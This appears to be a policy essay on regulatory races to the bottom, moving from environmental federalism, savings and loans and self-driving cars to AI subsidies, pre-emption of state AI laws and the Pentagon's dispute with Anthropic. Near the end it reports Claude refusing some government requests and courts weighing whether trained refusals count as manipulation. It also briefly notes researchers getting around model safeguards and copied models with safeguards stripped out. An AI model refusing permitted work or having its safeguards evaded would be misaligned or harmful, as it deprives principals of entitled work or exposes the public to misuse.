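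Governments find it hard to stop subsidising investment. Martín Espejo finds that almost every subsidy was still in force a year after it began, and that the number of subsidies grew even as public debt rose. The European Union relaxed its limits on members' subsidies during the pandemic and again after the invasion of Ukraine, and made some of the looser rules permanent.

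## When jurisdictions compete by loosening their rules

A state that wants to attract a firm can offer it weaker rules instead of money. Waiving a safety test costs the treasury nothing, so the concession does not appear in public accounts where journalists could find it, but it exposes the public to a higher chance of harm. If several jurisdictions compete this way, they may start a race to the bottom, with each setting lower standards than it would choose if the others kept theirs.

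In the early twentieth century, northern American states hesitated to ban child labour because factories might move south, where it was legal. Congress eventually set a national minimum standard, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1941. People often conflate the claim that competition makes rules looser with the claim that the looser rules are worse, but Swire (1996) separates them in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*. Someone who thinks the rules began too strict can accept the first claim and reject the second.

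In the usual argument, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Swire describes two identical states that each set their environmental standard at 7 on a ten-point scale, the level their residents want. One cuts its standard to attract the other's factories, and the other cuts its own to win them back. Both might end at 4, with as many factories as before and dirtier air. A national minimum of 7 would leave both better off.

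### Why competition might produce the right rules

In 1988 two economists, Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, published a model in which competing states do not race to loosen their rules. Richard Revesz, a law professor, used it to attack the case for national environmental standards. *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* (Revesz 1997) sets out the model's assumptions. There are many states, each too small to affect what investors can earn nationally. Capital moves freely, workers stay where they are, and pollution never crosses a border. More capital makes workers more productive and so raises their wages. Each government wants only what its residents want, and it chooses a tax on capital and a pollution standard.

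Suppose a state is deciding whether to tax capital, and investors can earn 10 on each unit elsewhere. In this state, to use invented numbers, the first unit would produce 14, the second 13, the third 12, and so on. Without a tax, investors bring five units, which produce 60. They take 50, and workers keep 10. If the state taxes each unit at 2, investors bring only three units, which produce 39. Investors take 30, the state 6 and workers 3, so residents have 9 instead of 10. A subsidy of 2 a unit would attract seven units and raise wages to 21, but it would cost 14 and leave residents with 7. Residents are therefore best off with no net tax, meaning a tax that covers only the services the capital uses, such as policing.

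The state then sets its standard. Suppose the strictest level is 10 and each point of loosening does 4 of harm to residents. The first point raises wages by 9, and the next four raise them by 7, 5, 3 and 1. The state loosens by three points, to 7, because a fourth would add only 3 to wages, less than the harm it would do. It has no reason to follow a neighbour that goes lower, since investors still require a return of 10 and its own gains and harms are the same. Its choice doesn't hurt other states either. The last unit of capital in each of them was earning investors 10 and adding nothing to wages, so nobody there loses when it leaves.

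Revesz compares states to shops that sell firms the right to locate within their borders, with the cost of following each state's rules as part of the price. He argues that if competition between shops is good for customers, people who want a national minimum standard have to explain why competition between states is different.

### Where the model breaks down

The answer depends on the assumptions, and small changes to the example move the standard in either direction.

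| Change to the example | Standard the state chooses |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| A tax on capital brings in 2 more with each step | 6 |
| A subsidy to capital costs 2 more with each step | 8 |
| Half of the harm falls in other states | 6 |
| Nine-tenths of the harm falls in other states | 5 |

A state that cannot raise enough money from residents may have to tax capital. A fourth step of loosening then brings 3 in wages and 2 in tax, more than the harm of 4. But the extra revenue comes from other states' tax bases, so the country gains nothing from it. A governor who values the political credit for a new plant at 2 also loosens too far.

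The third row is Revesz's own point. If a state already pays firms to come, each new plant costs it money, so it has a reason to make its rules stricter than residents would otherwise want. He concludes that competition is as likely to produce rules that are too strict as rules that are too loose. The same reasoning shows a risk for states that agree to stop competing with tax breaks. A governor who values the credit for attracting a plant at 2 and can pay 2 for it gains nothing more by also loosening the rules, and stays at 7. If an agreement forbids the payment, loosening the rules becomes the next best way to attract the plant.

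The last two rows matter most for technologies that can cause wide disasters. Each step does 4 of damage to the country, but a state that bears only a tenth of the harm counts 0.4, so it accepts a fifth step that brings 1 in wages. It would do this even if no firm could move, so the failure does not really come from a race between states. Revesz accepts that harm across borders can justify national action, but he thinks American air pollution law has handled it badly, because a state can meet the national limits by building tall chimneys near its downwind border. *Downwind and Out* reports evidence that firms or regulators choose sites for major polluters strategically.

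Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, divides pollution by how far it spreads. Drinking water quality affects almost only the people who drink the water, so he would let each place choose its own standard. National rules for it can be very wasteful. One study he cites estimated that a uniform standard for one group of contaminants cost households on the smallest water systems at least $650 a year more than it was worth to them. Greenhouse gases do the same damage wherever they are emitted, so he thinks the central government must set the limit. Most pollution falls between these two cases.

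Harm that comes later raises a similar problem. Oates replies that house prices fall when buyers expect future damage, so today's residents pay for their carelessness. This works when buyers know about a polluted well, but it does little for a rare accident that nobody can put a price on.

Swire's main objection is that real officials cannot work out how much industry a looser rule would bring, what it would do to wages and pollution, and how residents value one against the other. When nobody can check their estimates, officials can follow their own interests, and firms with a lot at stake push harder than residents do. Kirsten Engel, another legal scholar, replied to Revesz in 1997 with a survey of state environmental officials. Oates reports that 88 per cent of them said worries about where industry would locate affected their decisions. This shows that states compete, which Revesz never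 denied, but it is weaker evidence that their rules end up too loose.

Revesz also argues that if a national law stops states from competing on pollution, they will compete on worker safety instead, and if a law stops that, they will compete on taxes. He concludes that only ending state independence could stop the race. For a dangerous technology, though, moving the competition to taxes would still be useful. A bidding war in tax breaks wastes public money, as states found with data centres, but it does not make a reactor more likely to melt down.

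### When strict rules spread

Competition sometimes makes rules stricter, which the political scientist David Vogel called the California effect. Manufacturers build cars that meet California's emissions limits because the state has too many car buyers to give up. Once they have paid for the engineering, they have less reason to resist the same limits elsewhere. They may even welcome them, because rivals who sell only in laxer places will find the limits harder to meet. A strict state also shows that its standard can be met. Congress raised national car standards to California's level in 1990. California then went further, and by 1994 twelve eastern states had announced that they would follow.

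Strict rules in one jurisdiction can push others to tighten theirs, but Swire explains that this effect has narrow limits. It works for products, because California can ban the sale of dirty cars, but not for how factories make them, because American courts and trade agreements usually stop a government from excluding goods over pollution that happened elsewhere. It also fails if buyers can easily shop across the border. Many risky technologies endanger people where they are built or tested, and a strict neighbour has little influence there.

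The California effect also depends on national permission, because a national law can block state rules, which is called pre-emption. American law had let California set its own car standards, with federal approval, since the 1960s. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions cancelling that approval for several of the state's newest rules, and California sued.

Comparisons between countries have tended to favour Vogel. Holzinger and Sommerer (2011) studied the environmental policies of 24 countries from 1970 to 2005 and found a clear race to the top. Countries facing strong competition also looked for common international rules. But a country can tighten its laws while its inspectors do less to enforce them, and most of the American research is about enforcement.

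### What American inspectors do

States have the most freedom in enforcement. National law sets the limits on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste, but most states do the inspecting. In 2003 they carried out 96 per cent of inspections under the Clean Water Act. A governor who wants to seem friendly to business can send fewer inspectors without changing the law.

Firms respond to strict enforcement. Oates cites research by Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson, who found that new plants in polluting industries were 26 to 45 per cent more common in counties that met national air standards, where regulators were less demanding, than in counties that did not. But there is less historical evidence that jurisdictions race to loosen their rules. Smoke in American cities had been falling for two decades before Congress passed its main clean air law in 1970, and when President Reagan handed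 more responsibility back to the states in the 1980s, researchers found no general decline in the states' efforts.

A better test of a race is whether states loosen their rules when their rivals are laxer but don't tighten them when their rivals are stricter. Suppose a state inspects 30 of every 100 mines a year. If it is racing, it will cut back towards 20 when its rivals inspect 20, but stay at 30 when they inspect 40, because it already has the advantage. States that are only learning from each other would move in both directions.

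*Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation* (Woods, 2006) found this pattern in surface mining regulation. States adjusted their enforcement when it was stricter than that of regional competitors, but competitors' enforcement had no significant effect when it was the stricter of the two. States can compete for mining even though coal deposits are fixed in place, because companies can choose to open their next mine in a state with fewer inspectors.

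Konisky's *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007) examined how states enforced air, water and hazardous-waste rules from 1985 to 2000. States clearly reacted to the states they competed with for investment, but not in the one-sided way that a race to the bottom predicts. Some of their reactions looked as much like a race to the top.

*Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (Konisky, 2007) explains a difficulty with this method. If Ohio and Indiana react to each other, a simple comparison cannot show which state is following the other. Konisky therefore predicted each rival's enforcement from its income, population and similar features, and tested whether a state reacted to the predicted part. This works only if a rival's features affect the state's own enforcement solely through the rival's enforcement. He treated the other states in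 the same economic region as rivals, so if Michigan's real competitor for a factory is Tennessee, the test will miss it.

The same paper examined the states that should be most vulnerable, those with small or slow economies or with industries that move easily or pollute heavily. Only the size of the economy made much difference, and even that evidence was modest. In several cases, the only states that reacted were those expected to be least vulnerable.

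In *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited* (2026), Konisky and Woods examined 35 years of enforcement of the surface mining and air pollution laws and found robust evidence of the one-sided pattern in both. The mining result agrees with what Woods had found 20 years earlier, but Konisky had not found the pattern in air pollution. The new study covers more than twice as many years, which makes it easier to tell a one-way reaction from a two-way one. It also includes years in which states may have behaved differently, and it leaves out water and hazardous waste, where the race may be weaker. It is unclear which of these differences matters most.

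In mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents, which suggests that states are less likely to race when they expect Washington to step in. Washington has since become less likely to do so. When federal mining officials suspect that a state is ignoring a violation, they can send it a notice giving it ten days to act or explain itself. In February 2026 the government replaced a 2024 rule on these notices with the 2020 version, as Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *OSMRE Finalized Rule Reverting Ten-Day Notice Process to 2020 Framework* (2026) reports. The 2020 version gives officials more room to consult the state before they send a notice. The governor's party seems to matter less. *The politics of environmental enforcement* found that it did not affect how states reacted to their neighbours on hazardous waste.

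Some states have passed "No More Stringent" laws, which forbid their environmental agencies to go beyond federal requirements. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found that economic competition between states drove the spread of these laws.

The enforcement studies make it likely that American states relax enforcement when rival states do, in at least some fields. They do not measure how much extra pollution resulted, or whether residents would have preferred stricter enforcement. Two cases outside environmental law show more clearly what happened after a state loosened its rules.

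### California's savings and loan associations

Savings and loan associations were American lenders that used people's savings to make mortgage loans. Each could choose a state or federal charter, which determined whose rules it followed. Either way, a federal fund insured its deposits. California's regulator depended on fees from the lenders it chartered, so it lost money whenever one gave up its state charter.

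In the early 1980s, many state-supervised lenders moved to federal charters, which had become more attractive partly because they allowed mortgages with variable interest rates. In the 1981–82 financial year, 50 of the 93 lenders the state supervised switched to federal charters or merged with federal lenders, taking 68 per cent of the regulator's fees with them, according to *Partners in Crime* (Oshiro 1990). The regulator's staff fell from 175 in 1977 to 42 in 1983.

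California's legislature tried to win the lenders back. A 1982 bill by Assemblyman Pat Nolan let state-chartered lenders put all their assets into subsidiaries that could invest in almost anything, and Nolan argued that it might persuade lenders to keep their state charters. The Assembly passed it 67 to 1 and the Senate 22 to 1. A second law ended the requirement to examine each lender's solvency every two years. The state received 210 applications for new charters in 1983 and 1984. Lawrence Taggart, the state's regulator, told a meeting of angry applicants "I am pitching for you" when federal officials tried to limit insurance for new lenders.

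Between January 1983, when Nolan's law took effect, and September 1990, regulators took over 77 insolvent lenders in California. All but seven had state charters. All five lenders that had publicly supported the bill failed, one of them after merging with another of the five.

California's law was only one cause of the national crisis. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, the agency that insures American bank deposits, describes others, beginning with interest rates. Lenders had made 30-year mortgages at 6 to 10 per cent and now had to pay savers 10 to 12 per cent. By the end of 1982, before Nolan's law took effect, 415 lenders across the country were insolvent. Closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the government had only $6.3 billion in the insurance fund, so it let them stay open. The crisis eventually cost about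 $160 billion, and most of the loss therefore came after the worst of the interest-rate shock had passed.

Savers kept lending to insolvent firms because their deposits were insured. Suppose an owner puts in $3 million, collects $97 million in insured deposits, and makes a bet with even odds of gaining $20 million or losing $30 million. The bet loses $5 million on average, but the owner gains $8.5 million on average, because if the bet fails the owner loses only the original $3 million and the insurer pays the other $27 million. Congress had made such bets easier in 1980 by raising the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account.

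Looser rules let lenders make more kinds of risky investment, and a shortage of inspectors meant that few people were watching. William Black, a lawyer for the federal regulator, reviewed 29 failed California lenders and found that in 1985 they had 20 per cent of their assets in direct investments and land development, against 5 per cent for the industry nationally. However, the federal government had also loosened its rules, cutting the capital lenders had to hold and allowing them to finance property developers in full. The FDIC thinks risky development loans were probably the main cause of failures after 1982, and lenders could make those without California's law. The law clearly attracted reckless lenders, but nobody knows how many would have failed under a federal charter.

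This fits Swire's account of a race better than the prisoner's dilemma does. California was competing with Washington rather than with an identical state, and its regulator had its own budget to protect. The industry also gave more than $4.1 million in campaign money to California's state officials between 1979 and 1989. Most importantly, the losses fell on a national insurance fund and then on taxpayers across the country, only about a tenth of whom were Californians. Congress ended the competition in 1989 by generally limiting state-chartered lenders to the activities allowed for federal ones, with exceptions for well-capitalised lenders whose investments did not threaten the fund.

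### Self-driving cars in Arizona and California

Arizona openly used light rules to attract self-driving cars. In 2015 Governor Doug Ducey ordered state agencies to support their testing on public roads. The state did not require a special permit or public reports on how the cars performed. California required both, although its permit cost only $150.

In December 2016 the ride-hailing company Uber started a self-driving service in San Francisco without the permit California required for testing autonomous cars. It argued that its cars did not count as autonomous because a person sat behind the wheel. California cancelled the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber sent them to Arizona. The state's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed them "with open arms and wide open roads". Uber obtained a California permit a few months later, but Arizona remained an important base for its tests.

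On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by such a car. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. It had also recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and the operator in this car was looking at a phone.

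The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious accidents, concluded in 2019 that the operator's inattention was the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's weak safety practices and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors. It recommended that the state require companies to apply before they test and to explain how they will keep their operators alert.

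California's rules might not have saved Herzberg, since they did not require two operators or state testing of the braking software. But they did require companies to publish how often a human had to take over. Waymo, Google's sister company, reported about one takeover every 5,600 miles in California. After the crash, the *New York Times* learned from internal documents that Uber was struggling to reach 13 miles between takeovers in Arizona. The two companies tested under different conditions, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but California would have required Uber to publish its own.

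Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, whereas California's savings regulator had kept defending its lenders while federal officials were trying to restrain them. Part of the difference is that the victim was an Arizona resident and the cause was obvious within days, while losses on bad loans took years to appear and fell mostly on people in other states. Arizona kept its general approach, however. Under a 2021 law, a company that wants to run driverless cars must certify that they can obey traffic law and give the police a plan for dealing with them, but it does not have to wait for officials to judge whether the cars are safe.

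In 2026 California still requires companies to get separate permits to test with a driver, to test without one and to offer a service to the public, and a second agency must approve paid rides. The state can also withdraw a permit. In October 2023 it suspended permits held by Cruise, which General Motors owned, after a Cruise car that had struck a pedestrian in San Francisco dragged her along the road. Officials said Cruise had misrepresented how safe its cars were.

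Arizona's rules did give it an early lead. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, while San Francisco had no paid driverless rides until Cruise began charging fares in June 2022. But by late 2025 Waymo was running more cars in California than in Arizona, despite the extra permits. California has large, dense cities, many of the industry's engineers and a market too valuable to skip, so it could be strict without losing the industry, which a smaller state might not manage.

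Arizona's and California's rules have since become more alike in some ways. Arizona has let police cite the company behind a driverless car since 2018, and California gave its police a similar power to report traffic violations from July 2026. In 2025 California also proposed to allow tests of heavy self-driving trucks, which it had banned and Arizona had allowed for years. California may have been responding to competition, since truck developers had gone to Arizona and Texas, or its officials may have seen enough evidence from those states to think the tests were safe.

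## Artificial intelligence: military demand and the case against rules

Arizona used light rules to attract self-driving cars that might otherwise have stayed in California. American officials now make a similar argument for the whole country, saying that strict rules could lose the AI industry to China. The Pentagon also wants AI for weapons and intelligence, so fear of falling behind gives the government a reason both to buy the technology and to avoid restricting its developers.

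### What AI companies receive

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). For the 2027 fiscal year, it requested $29.5 billion for secure data centres and AI supercomputers that the government would own (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*). The Pentagon group that buys drones and other uncrewed weapons requested $55 billion for the same year, up from $225 million a year earlier (The Cipher Brief, *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*).

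Congress may not approve all the money requested. Adam Lackey, whose company sells AI planning software to the military, explains in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (2026) that parts of the 2027 plan relied on about $350 billion from a separate bill that leading Republicans on the spending committees did not support. An emergency request in June for $87.6 billion, mostly for defence, included no money specifically for AI software.

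Tax law helps the owners of data centres. Since July 2025 companies have been able to deduct the full cost of servers in the year they buy them, instead of spreading it over about six tax years. A profitable company that buys $1 billion of servers saves $210 million in federal tax either way, but now gets the money sooner. If it can earn 8 per cent a year on other investments, the change is worth about $26 million. Companies in every industry can do this, but few buy as much equipment as data-centre owners do. The same law raised the tax credit for building chip factories from 25 to 35 per cent.

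The government has also offered land, energy and investment. In July 2025 President Trump told agencies to make federal land available for large data centres, and the Energy Department picked four of its own sites. That November the department lent $1 billion to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy. In August 2025 the government bought about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded to the company.

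These sums are small compared with private investment. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. That is about 400 times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract. For the leading developers, the most valuable support may be the freedom to build without safety rules, an implicit subsidy whose value nobody has estimated.

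China invests less in AI than the United States, but the state pays for a larger share. Bank of America's analysts forecast in 2025 that China would invest $84 billion to $98 billion in AI that year, with up to $56 billion from government. Four American technology companies planned to spend a combined total of more than $300 billion, mostly from their own profits. Some Chinese local governments also cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips.

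### The rules that bind developers

No US federal law requires a developer to show that a powerful AI model is safe. Tam explains in *United States* that the federal government relies on voluntary safeguards, and that bills that would require audits or incident reports have not passed. The binding rules come from states. California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

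The Trump administration came close to a stricter policy in spring 2026, after Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find security flaws in software. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared one idea to the approval process for new drugs, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners, while some in the industry wanted 14 days. The White House invited AI executives to a signing, then abruptly postponed it, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

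On 2 June, Trump signed a version with 30 days, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency decides which models have dangerous hacking abilities, and developers choose whether to take part. Trump added a clause to stop officials from using the order to require licences.

The government can still put pressure on a developer that refuses. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June to obtain export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangements that grew out of the June order a "de facto" licensing system and complains that the administration has not published them. In September the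 leaders of six technology companies also signed an accord with Trump on controls and audits for advanced models. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that these commitments are voluntary too, but may influence what courts later consider reasonable behaviour.

### The argument that rules would help China

In January 2025 President Trump cancelled President Biden's order on AI safety, which had required companies building the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Trump also promised to strengthen America's "global AI dominance". Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", and warned that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armed forces.

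Companies made the argument more explicitly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's advice to the White House in March 2025, which described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google told officials that in a global competition "policy decisions will determine the outcome". In his June 2026 order, Trump said America led partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

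The reasoning resembles Lipman's warning that data centres would cross the river to Pennsylvania. If China will build the same systems anyway, an American rule does not prevent the danger and leaves a hostile government in charge of the technology. The argument is stronger for AI because losing a military technology to an enemy is worse than losing tax revenue to a neighbour.

### Overriding the states

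In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters warned that without the bar America would lose the AI race to China. In the Senate, Ted Cruz proposed a version that would have taken federal money from states that enforced such laws. Senators removed it by 99 votes to 1 (Butler 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). Cruz's party controlled the Senate, and many of the senators who voted against him wanted to compete with China but did not accept that this required stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws.

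A second attempt, through other legislation, failed in December 2025. On 11 December Trump signed an order telling the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state rules. Under its proposal, states could keep their general laws on fraud and child protection but "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had said that fifty sets of state rules would "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race".

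Pressure on the states had some effect even without a new federal law. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The lawsuits were probably not the only reason, since Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024.

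Proposals in Congress then began to pair limits on state regulation with federal safety rules. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. It would also have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the safety rules would have expired after three years too.

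Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would pre-empt state rules only on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed that the national rules should be a minimum. If Congress required an audit every two years, for instance, Illinois could keep its yearly audits, while a state with weaker rules would have to meet the national standard. Obernolte had not agreed by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

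The harm from an AI disaster could cross state borders, so there is a good case for national rules that does not depend on China. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who opposes broad pre-emption, would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government. Matt Schruers, who represents technology companies, told the same panel that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small firms. But the main state safety laws apply to large developers, and the ten-year bar would have removed state protections without replacing them with national safety rules.

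### Europe's delay

The European Union has also slowed its rules, for somewhat different reasons. Its AI Act of 2024 puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, policing and power grids. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In June the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys, according to Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*.

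When Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, proposed delaying the EU's rules on high-risk AI, she said companies needed technical standards and guidelines before they could comply. "This is not about backing down from the rules," she told reporters, as quoted in TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The standards were late, and Joerg Heidrich, a German technology lawyer, thought the original deadline was practically impossible to meet, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*. But the Commission also wanted to make European companies more competitive, and it had faced lobbying from American and European firms and complaints from Washington.

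The EU tightened other parts of the law, banning AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent and giving its AI Office more power over general-purpose models, according to Biometric Update's *EU pushes AI Act deadlines for high-risk systems, including biometrics*. The delay did not cover the duties on developers of the most powerful models, which began in August 2025. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, calls the changes cosmetic and argues that Brussels has only gained time. The delay is therefore weak evidence that competition has undone European regulation. A second postponement after the standards were ready would be much stronger evidence.

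### How long a lead lasts

Abiri argues that dropping safety rules to beat China makes sense only if the lead would last, the rules slow developers substantially, and being ahead makes the country safer overall. He thinks all three assumptions are false.

On the first, he points out that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Those figures, from early 2024 to early 2025, come from scores based on which chatbot's answers users preferred. Users may not notice a difference that matters in hacking or research, so the gap in ability could be wider than the gap in scores.

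Time is a better measure of the gap. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, told senators that the United States was six to 12 months ahead of China and that the Commerce Department's latest evaluation showed the lead growing by a few months. This counts against the idea that the gap is simply vanishing. But Chinese models have also improved quickly. On 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first on an independent index among models that anyone can download, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

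A lead of several months could matter. If an American model can find software flaws that Chinese models cannot yet find, American companies have that time to repair them before an attacker can use a similar model. A lead could also grow if AI systems did most of the work of building their successors. Abiri's evidence that leads are short does not rule out either possibility.

Michael also said that chips, power, innovation and capital sustained the lead. He said Chinese companies were eroding it by "distilling" American models, which means training a cheaper model to imitate their answers. Yet in December 2025 the administration agreed to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD for Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted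 its H200 deliveries. If the administration's overriding aim had been to preserve the lead, it would probably have restricted chip sales first, before it turned to state safety laws.

### How much rules slow developers

Abiri also argues that good rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty. His evidence comes largely from environmental regulation, which he says created Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. That is an exaggeration, since both companies also received large subsidies. Becker and Henderson's research on new factories suggests that strict rules can have an economic cost, and it would be useful to estimate how large that cost would be for AI.

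The table compares several delays with a lead of six or 12 months.

| Delay | Share of a six-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as some in the industry wanted | 8% | 4% |
| 30 days, the limit in Trump's order | 16% | 8% |
| Six weeks, Anthropic's voluntary delay to training in late 2026 | 23% | 12% |
| 90 days, the limit in the May draft | 49% | 25% |

These figures overstate the burden of review. A developer can work on its next model while the government tests the current one. Each model would come out 30 days late, but the delays would not add up, so the United States would lose one month of its lead in total.

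A rule that slowed development itself would erode more of the American lead over time. If American developers worked 10 per cent more slowly, they would make 10.8 months of progress in a year and lose 1.2 months of their lead to a rival that kept up its full speed. A nine-month lead would then last seven and a half years, or longer if the rival relied on copying American models, because it would slow down too. The lead could shrink much faster if AI began to speed up its own development, since a small difference in pace could then become a large one.

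Since August 2023, China has required companies to have their public chatbots assessed and registered before release, mainly to control political content. These rules did not stop Chinese developers from becoming much more competitive, though the developers might have done even better without them.

Supporters of deregulation fairly reply that rules can grow, as American nuclear licensing did. Publishing a safety plan might cost a company with billions in revenue very little, but a licence that officials could withhold for years might make it lose the race. Their argument is therefore much stronger against licensing than against publishing plans, reporting accidents or hiring auditors, which is mostly what the state laws require.

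### Whether a lead makes a country safer

Third, Abiri expects that as countries race, deregulation will first increase cyberattacks and disinformation, then help small groups make biological weapons, and finally encourage governments to deploy systems they cannot control. His claim that racing "guarantees" this last outcome is too strong, because a careful winner might still keep control.

The best reply to Abiri is that American restraint would not remove any of these dangers if Chinese developers carried on. Michael told senators that Chinese companies strip out the safeguards when they copy American models, and that the copies could then help people make cyber, biological or chemical weapons. If he is right, however, this also suggests that a more capable American model leads to a more capable Chinese copy, so racing ahead without protecting the models would give Chinese developers much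 of the benefit. Rules that required American developers to prevent copying and theft would make the American lead last longer.

Testing can also make a lead in AI more useful. The government can warn hospitals and banks about a new model's hacking abilities only if somebody has measured them before release. Trump's June order provides for such testing and gives selected operators of critical infrastructure early access to models so that they can strengthen their defences. The administration has thus accepted that some oversight improves security, but it has kept participation voluntary for companies.

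### The Pentagon and Anthropic

An AI supplier can also limit what its customers do with its products, and in 2026 the Pentagon punished one for doing so. The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in March 2025, and Anthropic became the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. In September 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, according to Anthropic's court petition, the company agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons.

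On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to give up the two limits, and it refused. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that on 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude posed "a significant supply chain risk", and that three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The government normally reserves the supply chain risk label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

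The government first argues that commanders who depend on a system in combat need to know that it will work. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had refused some requests from government users. The company and the government had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Michael and other officials add that elected leaders, not a private company with a veto, should decide how the armed forces fight, subject to the law. "They don't want to do the things that we need them to do," Michael told CNBC in November, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

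Anthropic's supporters accept that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, but they object that it also tried to keep Anthropic out of other companies' defence work. The government answers that Claude was built into contractors' systems, so cancelling one contract would not have removed it.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts reached different conclusions about them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under the first law, which concerns an "adversary" that sabotages or subverts military systems. Lin held that a company openly enforcing its contract was doing neither. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by acting to make "a public example" of the company.

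On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, which covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse tasks as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority also found that the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public advocacy of AI safety, led to the designation.

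Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The majority's reading could apply well beyond AI. National Law Review suggests it might cover a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

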